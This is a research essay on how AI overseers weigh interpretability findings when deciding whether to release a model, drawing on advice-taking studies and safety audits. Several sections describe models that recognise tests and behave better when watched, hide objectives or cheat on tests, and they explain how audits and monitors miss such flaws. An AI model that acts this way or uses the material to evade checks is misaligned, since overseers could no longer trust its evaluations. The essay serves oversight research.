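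The AI's own errors would produce the same pattern. While the AI was in use, it flagged 10.66% of all scans, and radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.25% of patients. Similar systems detect 88% of clots on average. If 10.25% was the true clot rate and this AI also detected 88% of clots, about 85% of its alarms and 99% of its all-clears were right. The radiologists agreed with the AI at close to these rates, so they could have been correcting its mistakes without being biased against alarms. The calculation can't prove this, because it takes the number of clots from the radiologists' own diagnoses and the detection rate from other systems.

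Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which hints at whether the radiologist or the AI was right the first time. Judging by the percentages that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report, the radiologist had rejected the AI's alarm on the first scan for only about 26 of these patients. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of these 26 cases and that there was one in 31%, or about eight patients. Some of those clots could have formed after the first scan, and patients who come back for another scan are not typical.

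In the opposite case, where the radiologist diagnosed a clot and the AI did not, both found no clot in 54% of second scans. The radiologists may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have removed the clot before the second scan.

The radiologists also rejected fewer alarms over time, from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second. They may have learned that the alarms were usually right, which would mean that the AI had earned a reputation, or they may have become less critical, which would be automation bias. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and pressure from the hospital to avoid missed diagnoses could have had the same effect.

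The average also obscures how much radiologists differed in their trust of the same tool, even after years of using it. The typical radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of alarms to rejecting almost none. Among the 5% who rejected the most, the rate fell from at least 65% to 30% by the second year but had risen to about 50% by the fifth.

An overseer would get much less of this experience. Half of the radiologists who received alarms had at least 239, and other tests or a patient's recovery could later show whether an alarm had been right. An AI company makes far fewer releases, and an alarm that stops one may never be confirmed. Overseers could therefore spend years as inexperienced with alarms as the radiologists were in their first year, when nearly a third of alarms had no effect on the diagnosis.

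The study didn't record what radiologists thought before seeing the AI's result, and the share of scans on which they diagnosed a clot barely changed after the AI was introduced, from 10.11% to 10.25%. They might have reached most of the same conclusions without it.

### Who has to prove what

An AI company could tell its overseers to release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or to hold it back unless someone shows that it is safe. Companies have used both rules. Google's process for deploying a possibly misaligned model requires a judgement that dangerous propensities are very unlikely, which puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the burden of proof was on the testers who had doubts.

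In theory, these rules should change the deployment threshold but not the weight given to the evidence. Suppose "prove it is dangerous" means a threshold of 90% and "prove it is safe" means a threshold of 10%. The table shows how much weight overseers must give a correct finding to reach the right decision.

| Starting belief and finding | "Prove it is dangerous" | "Prove it is safe" |
|---|---|---|
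| 5% chance of danger, then a correct alarm | More than 0.89 | More than 0.05 |
| 30% chance of danger, then a correct all-clear | None, since the overseer would deploy anyway | More than 0.67 |

At the average weight of 0.39, overseers would release the dangerous model under the first rule and hold back the safe one under the second. A rule can therefore decide the outcome without changing how much weight overseers give the evidence.

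The default rule for judging a model might also change how much weight people give to evidence. People told that a model counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may start with a lower estimate of the danger, so a warning would be further from their own opinion. In Yaniv's research, the better-informed judges gave distant advice about half as much weight as advice close to their own view. Under the opposite rule, a finding that the model is safe would be the distant one, so either rule could lead people to discount the evidence needed to overturn its default.

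The two rules probably wouldn't have equal effects, because alarms are easier to support than all-clears. An overseer who demands proof of safety may therefore doubt a correct all-clear for longer than one who demands proof of danger would doubt a correct alarm.

Neither the hospital study nor the experiments on labels compared the two rules. A direct test would give people the same findings under each rule, then record their decision and their estimates of the danger before and after seeing the findings. If researchers recorded only the decision, they couldn't tell whether the rule had changed what people believed or only how much danger they would accept.

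## Whether laboratory findings carry over to real deployment decisions

No published experiment seems to have measured how much weight real overseers give interpretability findings. The closest measurements come from studies of students estimating the dates of historical events, doctors reading scans and online workers assessing loans. One can judge how well these results apply to an AI company by looking at how people's use of advice changes when a decision more closely resembles deploying a model, and at what developers and their reviewers have published about real deployment decisions.

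### How a release differs from an experiment

| How a release differs | Likely effect on a correct alarm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The overseers are experienced | More discounting | Logg and colleagues' professionals discounted an algorithm's advice more than lay people did, but not all professionals give advice low weights |
| They make each decision once | More discounting | The hospital radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's alarms in the second year than in the first, so practice may matter |
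| They rarely learn whether an alarm was right | More discounting | A good tool can't earn a reputation, although Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people discounted good advisers even with feedback |
| The stakes are high | Unclear | A bonus made no significant difference to Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, but a larger one made people solving mazes reject more wrong answers |
| They have many kinds of evidence | More discounting of each kind | People gave several opinions about the same total weight as one |

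These are guesses about the direction of each effect, and the effects may not be additive. The effect in the last row could be large. Suppose an overseer who sees a 5% chance of danger hears from four teams. Three have tested the model's behaviour and think it is safe, while the interpretability team raises a correct alarm. If the overseer splits a total weight of 0.39 equally among the four reports, the estimated chance of danger rises to about 13%. If the alarm were the only report and got the full weight, the estimate would rise to 42%.

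Real safety cases combine evidence like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four separate arguments that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. They concern the company's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad models, the way it trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment. An overseer could accept a worrying finding about a model's internals and still think the other arguments outweigh it.

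Overseers should sometimes base a deployment decision on evidence other than interpretability. Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for deployment in a sensitive field, and failing any one would block it, whatever the interpretability evidence showed.

### Groups and accountability

Overseers also decide in groups. In *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012), Minson and Mueller had people estimate quantities alone or in pairs and then showed them other people's estimates. The pairs gave those estimates less weight than individuals did, apparently because working together had made them more confident.

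Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt replied in 2013 that pairs should give outside opinions less weight than individuals do, because a pair's joint estimate is already more accurate. If n equally good people make independent estimates and average them, the right weight for one more equally good opinion is 1/(n + 1). That is 0.5 for one person, 0.33 for a pair and 0.17 for a group of five. Minson and Mueller maintained that the pairs had still given outside opinions too little weight.

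This dispute disappears when the evidence is perfect, because a group of any size should then give the evidence a weight of 1. But a committee that usually has good reason to trust itself over a single outsider may find it especially hard to make an exception.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that organisations often spread oversight across individuals, levels of a hierarchy and outside bodies. A finding can have less influence at each step. Suppose a safety committee and a chief executive both see a 5% chance that a model has a problem, and both move their estimates 39% of the way towards whatever figure they are given. A correct alarm, which counts as 100%, raises the committee's estimate to 42%. If the committee passes on that estimate instead of the original finding, the executive's estimate rises to only 19%. In practice, the committee may know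 enough to accept the alarm outright, or the executive may ask to see the finding itself.

Overseers must also answer for their decisions, but accountability doesn't always make people more careful. In their review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that it helps most when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and expect to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who have already committed to a choice tend to look for ways to defend it. An executive who has announced a launch date may therefore discount a warning more if they have to justify their decision to others.

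Accountability can reduce automation bias. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), people who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy were less likely to make errors by relying on a machine. This suggests that accountable overseers would more often question a false report that a model is safe, but it is not evidence that they would accept correct warnings more often.

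### The interpretability audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first interpretability audit of a frontier model before its release. The audit examined a weakness in the behavioural tests. Sonnet 4.5 could often tell that researchers were testing it, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. It called out a scenario as a test, or refused it for that reason, in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor. Good test results might therefore overstate how well it would behave with real users, especially if it also recognised tests without saying so.

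Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can label, to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On tests for misaligned behaviour, features related to fake or fictional content were among those that had strengthened most during training. The researchers then suppressed these and similar representations one at a time and reran some of the tests. The table shows how often the model took misaligned actions.

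| Test | Sonnet 4.5 normally | Sonnet 4.5 with a representation suppressed | The older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented temptations, such as a chance to delete incriminating files | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the representation | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |

Suppressing ten randomly chosen features caused no misaligned actions on the invented temptations, so the increase was probably not just a result of disturbing the model. But on a third test, about financial crimes, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero whatever the researchers suppressed. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that some of the representations combined recognising a test with behaving ethically.

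Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested. It acknowledged that this left some doubt about several results, but remained confident that the model was significantly more honest and harmless than its predecessors. It said the interpretability work had helped significantly in understanding the problem.

The finding was clearly part of the safety assessment, but it is much less clear that it affected the release. Anthropic wrote that all the testing had informed the deployment. However, its section on the release decision covers only tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and how those tests determined the level of protection the model needed. It does not mention the alignment assessment or the interpretability audit.

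The model's release doesn't show that anyone ignored the interpretability finding. Suppose Anthropic's standard was that the new model should be no worse than Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions in about 11% of the invented scenarios meant to tempt it. The new model's rate was 0% in behavioural tests and 9% in the most worrying interpretability result. Both rates are below 11%, so an overseer could have given the interpretability result any weight from 0 to 1 and still released the model.

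When the researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4 in the scenarios invented to tempt the models. If the final model had done the same, an overseer using this standard would have faced the harder task of choosing between the behavioural and interpretability results.

Anthropic also argued that better interpretability might not have settled the matter, because even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not be enough to give confidence about its behaviour in the real world. It said researchers would also need to see the model act in realistic, high-stakes situations. An overseer who agrees can accept a finding about test behaviour as correct and still consider it insufficient for a deployment decision.

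### Findings that developers report and decisions that change

Later models recognise tests too. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but said the trend was worth watching closely. Konrad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

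Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's analysis of internal activity during a safety audit of Claude as a success for interpretability. By their definition, success requires a decision that people would not have made otherwise. For Sonnet 4.5, the best candidate for such a decision is a change to the tests. Anthropic called test recognition an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic, and added a filter that rejected obviously artificial messages. The filter reduced the model's recognition of tests by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. But the model had often said openly that it suspected a test, so Anthropic might have added the filter without analysing the model's internal activity.

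Interpretability research also often gives overseers little to act on. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough.

Visible harm seems to have more influence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which models misbehaved. Their willingness to accept a delay counts against the simple view that money decides everything. But they were responding to incidents that had already happened, and interpretability findings are most valuable when they reveal a risk before it leads to an incident.

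Public documents probably give a skewed picture of how often interpretability findings change deployment decisions. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so outsiders might never hear about a finding that led a company to abandon a model or retrain it for months. Published cards therefore come mostly from cases in which the evidence did not stop the release, and this could be true even of a company that always heeded its interpretability team.

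### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has no product to release, has judged some of Anthropic's evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

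Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

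An outsider and a developer can agree that the risk is low while weighing the same evidence very differently. The disagreement would matter more with a more capable model. An overseer who thinks current models are safe because they are well aligned might release the next one on similar evidence, while one who thinks they are safe because they can't do much harm would need new evidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues might have trusted the evidence less because they had no stake in the release, as the incentive view predicts, or because they couldn't verify it, which would make their caution reasonable. Their review was relatively brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR isn't always critical of the evidence it receives. In its *Review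 of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, the reviewers found the evidence generally clear.

More access doesn't guarantee agreement on what the evidence means. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's so that outsiders could judge information the company can't publish, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR used extensive internal data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't easily check whether METR weighed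 it correctly.

The same assessment shows how hard it is to tell whether advice changed a decision. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR's view may have influenced the decision. However, Anthropic said it had based the decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

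Cotra argues that talk of auditing such claims is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A company's good results might mean only that training taught its models to do well on the tests.

### Investigators who looked for a planted flaw

In an auditing game, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the right answer, they can more easily see what the investigators do with correct evidence. Marks and colleagues ran one of these games in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), training a model to seek high scores by exploiting weaknesses in how its answers were graded, and to hide that it was doing so.

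In an auditing game, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three could inspect the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only use the model from the outside. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also probed the model's behaviour and searched the training data, so their success can't be attributed to interpretability alone. The game shows that people can act on correct evidence about a model when their only job is to find a flaw. None of the teams had spent months preparing to release the model, and finding something wrong with it counted as success.

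In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

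| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that wrote many openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Answers from the model after researchers steered its internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

Some tools made the agent perform worse, only partly because they gave it bad evidence. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. The summaries contained useful information, but the agent relied on them too much. When it read the summaries, it questioned the models roughly a third as often. It found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs without the summaries, but in only 37 with them.

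The agent also failed to see what some correct evidence meant. One model secretly cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described exactly this, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

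The agent wasn't defending an earlier opinion of the model, so none of these failures is egocentric discounting. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one. A chief executive who receives a clear warning only has to check whether the evidence supports it. The interpretability team has to come up with the hypothesis, and could have all the evidence it needs without ever producing a warning for the executive to accept or reject.

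The agent did use some interpretability evidence well. One model was biased against AI regulation. When the agent investigated one version of this model with chat alone, it found the bias in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder that pointed to features about regulation and criticism of government, it found the bias in 8. The agent ran on a small model that newer systems have since surpassed, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what tools reveal and what agents find may narrow as agents improve.

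### Language models that weigh the evidence

Developers already use AI to review safety evidence. For example, Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August risk report. An AI reviewer has no bonus at stake, but it might still favour some sources over others.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight language models in 2024. When asked to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, all eight models rated the experts higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked which source they would bet on. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better source half the time. The models bet on the algorithm too often, including 69.9% of the time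 when the task was predicting students' performance.

Bo and colleagues repeated the tests in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, which were much better at choosing the more accurate source. The newer models' stated trust was close to neutral on average, though they rated the algorithm higher more often than the older models had. A language model's stated trust in a source is therefore a poor guide to how it will use that source, and results from one generation may not hold for the next. An AI reviewer might weigh the same interpretability finding differently depending on whether the briefing attributes it to a tool or to researchers.

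## Which interventions raise appropriate reliance

An expert label or a fluent explanation can make overseers believe a finding more, but usually does so whether or not the finding is correct. A useful intervention has to increase acceptance of correct findings more than acceptance of wrong ones. Increasing acceptance of all findings would be enough if the evidence were perfect, but overseers don't know that it is. If a company taught them to trust every finding, they would accept a wrong one as soon as a tool made a mistake.

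Many interventions help in one case and hurt in the other, so their overall effect depends on how often the tool is right. Let μ be the probability that it is right. If an intervention changes people's accuracy by a when the tool is right and by b when it is wrong, then

overall change in accuracy = μa + (1 − μ)b

Suppose an intervention makes people more suspicious, which lowers their accuracy by 5 percentage points when the tool is right and raises it by 20 when the tool is wrong. Their overall accuracy rises by 2.5 points if the tool is right 70% of the time, but falls by 3.75 points if it is right 95% of the time and by 5 points if it is always right. This matters because researchers designed many of these interventions to reduce overreliance.

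Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five that it worsened it, and six that it had no clear effect. Making people think harder and offering a second opinion tended to help, while showing the AI's uncertainty did not. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices.

### Asking for a judgement first

A company could have each overseer write down how dangerous they think a model is before hearing from the interpretability team. This should stop them from simply adopting the team's view, but it could also make them cling to their own.

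*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI that Mars was considering using. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

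Those who answered first agreed with the AI less. When it flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. The table shows how often each group was right about the findings that experts tend to agree on, where the correct answer is most certain.

| When the radiologist saw the AI's output | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
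| With the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| After recording a diagnosis | 94% | 66% |

Taken at face value, these figures imply that answering first helps only when the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. But 19 people are too few to establish such small differences, and the two groups had nearly the same overall accuracy (91% and 90%).

More worrying for overseers, the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with it, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found the AI less useful than the other radiologists did and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

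Whether radiologists answered first made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. They reported 65% of the flagged ones if they had answered first and 67% if they hadn't, perhaps because they looked more carefully at these findings either way. An alarm about a dangerous model is also critical, so forming an opinion first might do less to keep overseers from acting on it than the overall results suggest.

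*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation about a patient when it matched their own judgement. This can be reasonable, because a recommendation is more likely to be right if a competent person has independently reached the same conclusion. But an overseer who has just recorded that a model is safe may accept evidence that supports this judgement more readily than evidence that contradicts it.

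Recording a first estimate lets the company see later whether the evidence changed anything. The practice may do less harm if the estimate is private and expressed as a probability, since people tend to defend choices they have publicly committed to.

### Prompts that make people think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they can't accept advice without thinking, for example by asking for their own judgement first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) compared three forms of it in an online experiment with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified that ingredient a quarter of the time.

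Some people saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestions, or wait 30 seconds for them. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly. Across the three groups, delaying the suggestions reduced the share of people who followed the AI to the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| Help from the AI | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
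|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Immediate suggestions | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestions after a delay or extra step | 57% | 27% |

People's accuracy when the AI was wrong more than tripled when they were forced to think, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have done worse when the AI was right. The figures imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. This fits the remark by Vasconcelos and colleagues that forcing also reduced reliance on correct advice. By the formula above, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy if the AI had been right more than about 80% of the time. If the AI had always been right, forcing would have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

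A more recent experiment is closer to an executive's work, because people had to approve a document instead of a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

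In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, no group that answered questions differed significantly from the group without questions, either in accepting bad drafts or in rejecting good ones. The researchers conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, and people who answered them did miss fewer errors than people who answered the what-if questions. But when the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. People considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most bad drafts. Asking executives which briefing format they prefer may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

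Other researchers disagree about how well forcing works. *AI Watchdog* (2026) says forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also cites evidence that people are better at telling good claims from bad ones when an AI phrases its assessment as a question instead of explaining it. But *Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing may have made automation bias worse.

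Some people also dislike being slowed down. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate this more willingly than ordinary users. Overseers make few release decisions, so an extra hour on each would add little to their workload. But forcing people to slow down mainly addresses inattention. An overseer who has already thought hard about a model and expects it to be safe might use the extra hour to find more reasons to dismiss a warning.

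### Explanations that are cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort, so a good explanation should make checking much easier than solving the problem alone.

One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. An AI that was right 80% of the time named an exit, and some people also saw its route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In the small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

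How many wrong answers people accepted depended on the form of the explanation. People who read written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted a wrong answer.

Highlighting the route comes closest to passing the test. The study reports overreliance and overall accuracy, not how often people accepted correct answers, so the highlighting may have made people less accurate when the AI was right. But overall accuracy rose in the hardest mazes, so any such loss there must have been smaller than the gain from reduced overreliance.

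Two later experiments support the idea. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw only part of the AI's explanation, which was meant to make them think harder to fill in the rest. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no explanation, but people who saw the full explanation did better still. In both tasks, people could check an explanation fairly easily by adding up distances or rereading a sentence.

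*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however good the explanation is. This could explain why Warren and colleagues found no clear effect in their fact-checking experiment. It also fits the apartment experiments, in which a simple message about unusual layouts helped people correct the model by showing them where to look.

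An interpretability team could try to make its evidence easy for an overseer to check. Before suppressing a representation to show what it does, the team could write down whether the model will misbehave on each of 20 new tasks. The overseer would then only have to count the correct predictions. If the team's claim were false and its predictions no better than coin flips, it would get 18 or more right about once in 5,000 attempts. But the result would cover only those 20 tasks, not everything the model might do after release.

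### Practice on models with known flaws

Overseers could also learn to trust a good tool by watching it work. This might help even if telling them the tool's success rate does not, since people in the face experiment revised their beliefs in much the same way whether or not they knew the AI's accuracy.

In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) studied what people learn from repeated advice. In their third experiment, 160 students estimated distances between European capitals. They estimated each distance first alone and then with advice from either the best or the worst of 76 earlier participants. Half of the students knew their adviser's rank. The researchers used the first estimates to test whether advice on earlier questions had improved the students' own judgement. The table shows the average error of these first estimates, as a percentage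 of the true distance.

| Adviser | Did students know the rank? | Error before any advice | Error once they had an adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Yes | 68% | 32% |
| Best | No | 56% | 37% |
| Worst | Yes | 63% | 66% |
| Worst | No | 58% | 67% |

The best adviser made students much more accurate on new questions, and the worst didn't make them significantly less accurate. Knowing the adviser's rank made no significant difference. Students who didn't know the rank could still tell roughly how good their adviser was, but they underestimated the gap between the best and the worst. They put the best adviser's average error at 37% and the worst adviser's at 49%, when the true figures were 22% and 146%.

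Across the three experiments, this learning accounted for at least three-quarters of the benefit of having a good adviser, and moving towards the advice on the question at hand accounted for the rest. But the students answered many similar questions and could learn, for example, that they tended to guess too high. Release decisions are rarer and more varied, and the experiments don't show that practice makes people accept a warning that contradicts their opinion.

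Overseers could get practice from models with planted flaws that they don't get from real releases. Researchers outside the interpretability team would prepare a set of models, some with a hidden flaw and some without. The team would examine the models without knowing which were flawed and brief the overseer on each one. The overseer would record an estimate of how likely the model was to be flawed, then learn the answer. AuditBench contains 56 models, which suggests that building such a set is feasible. The set would need clean models so that the overseer could learn how often the interpretability tool raises false alarms. The flawed models should pass ordinary behavioural tests, since overseers most need the tool when those tests miss a flaw.

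Even a short series of tests could greatly change how much an overseer should trust a tool's alarm. An overseer who thinks the tool is equally likely to be perfect or no better than a coin flip should raise their estimate that a model is unsafe from 5% to only 14% after an alarm. If they had first watched the tool classify five test models correctly, the same alarm should raise it to 77%, or to 99% after ten correct classifications.

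But a tool might find planted flaws and still miss the kind that arise in ordinary training. Suppose that, after the tests, the overseer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the tool gives random answers about real models and a two-in-three chance that it is always right. An alarm should then raise the estimate to only 21%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, so the company would have to make the planted flaws more realistic.

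Practice with an imperfect tool would also show overseers its mistakes, and the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found could then lead overseers to trust a good tool too little. Overseers should at least see their own mistakes on the same models too, although a similar comparison did not remove the aversion in those experiments.

### Letting people adjust the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose whether to use a statistical model. People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. How much they could adjust the forecasts mattered little, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily a lot.

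Adjusting the output of a perfect source can only make it worse. For example, moving a correct forecast by ten points in either direction creates a ten-point error. If the source is imperfect, an adjustment might cancel out part of its error.

Yet letting people adjust a perfect source could still be worthwhile if they would otherwise ignore it. An overseer who dismisses a correct alarm keeps an estimate of 5%, while one who accepts it but subtracts ten points goes from 100% to 90%, which is enough to stop the release at either a 10% or a 50% threshold. Adjusting an all-clear is riskier, because adding ten points to a correct estimate of 0% gives 10%, and a cautious overseer with a 10% threshold would then hold back a safe model.

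Letting people adjust a forecast would presumably make them more willing to accept wrong forecasts too, so this intervention passes the test only if they tend to adjust in the right direction. A finding that a model is dangerous is also hard to adjust slightly. A company could instead let overseers choose among responses such as retraining the model, delaying its release or limiting it to selected partners, without letting them disregard the finding.

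### Hiding unreliable advice

A tool could limit the damage from wrong advice by showing advice only when it is likely to be right. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and chose treatments. An AI estimated the likelihood of each condition.

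On the conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without its help and 50% when they saw its predictions. Another group saw a message that the AI was leaving the decision to them. Jabbour and colleagues already knew the right answers, so they could hide every wrong prediction. To imitate an imperfect filter, they also hid a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions.

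Hiding the predictions partly restored the clinicians' accuracy, but it also led them to leave more conditions untreated than they did without the AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. The clinicians had all confirmed that they understood the message, which didn't indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may still have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

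Overseers could make the same mistake with an "inconclusive" interpretability report. Suppose the tool is inconclusive for 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, perhaps because dangerous models are harder to interpret. An inconclusive result should then raise the overseer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 14%. An overseer who holds back models above a 10% threshold should hold this one back, but one who treats the result as uninformative would release it.

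Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, propose fitting the advice to the person. Their AI learns where an expert tends to be wrong and when that expert accepts advice, and it withholds advice that isn't worth the expert's time. It did well in simulations based on real data about human behaviour. But such a system could withhold an alarm because it predicted that the overseer would reject it, and the most stubborn overseers would then get the fewest warnings. Designers can reduce this risk by setting the system to give a bad decision much more weight than time spent on disagreements, as would be appropriate for a deployment decision.

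Hiding advice makes sense only if some of it is wrong. With a perfect tool, every hidden finding would be correct.

### Dividing the decision

Another option is to assign each case either to a person or to the AI, instead of combining their judgements. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this for radiology because the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists they studied more accurate on average. This needs care, because the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues suggests that people may decide differently when they know that a machine has passed a case to them.

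A company can divide the questions within a release decision between a tool and its chief executive, though it can't easily assign whole releases to one or the other. For example, the tool's finding could settle whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, while the executive decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The finding would then have a weight of 1 on the first question, whatever the executive thought of it.

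Stopping every flagged model would be ideal if the evidence were perfect, and it can be reasonable even with a flawed tool. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a tool that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones would flag 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones. The company should block them all if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.1 times (95/45) as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. This is the same as having a deployment threshold below a 32% chance that the model is dangerous.

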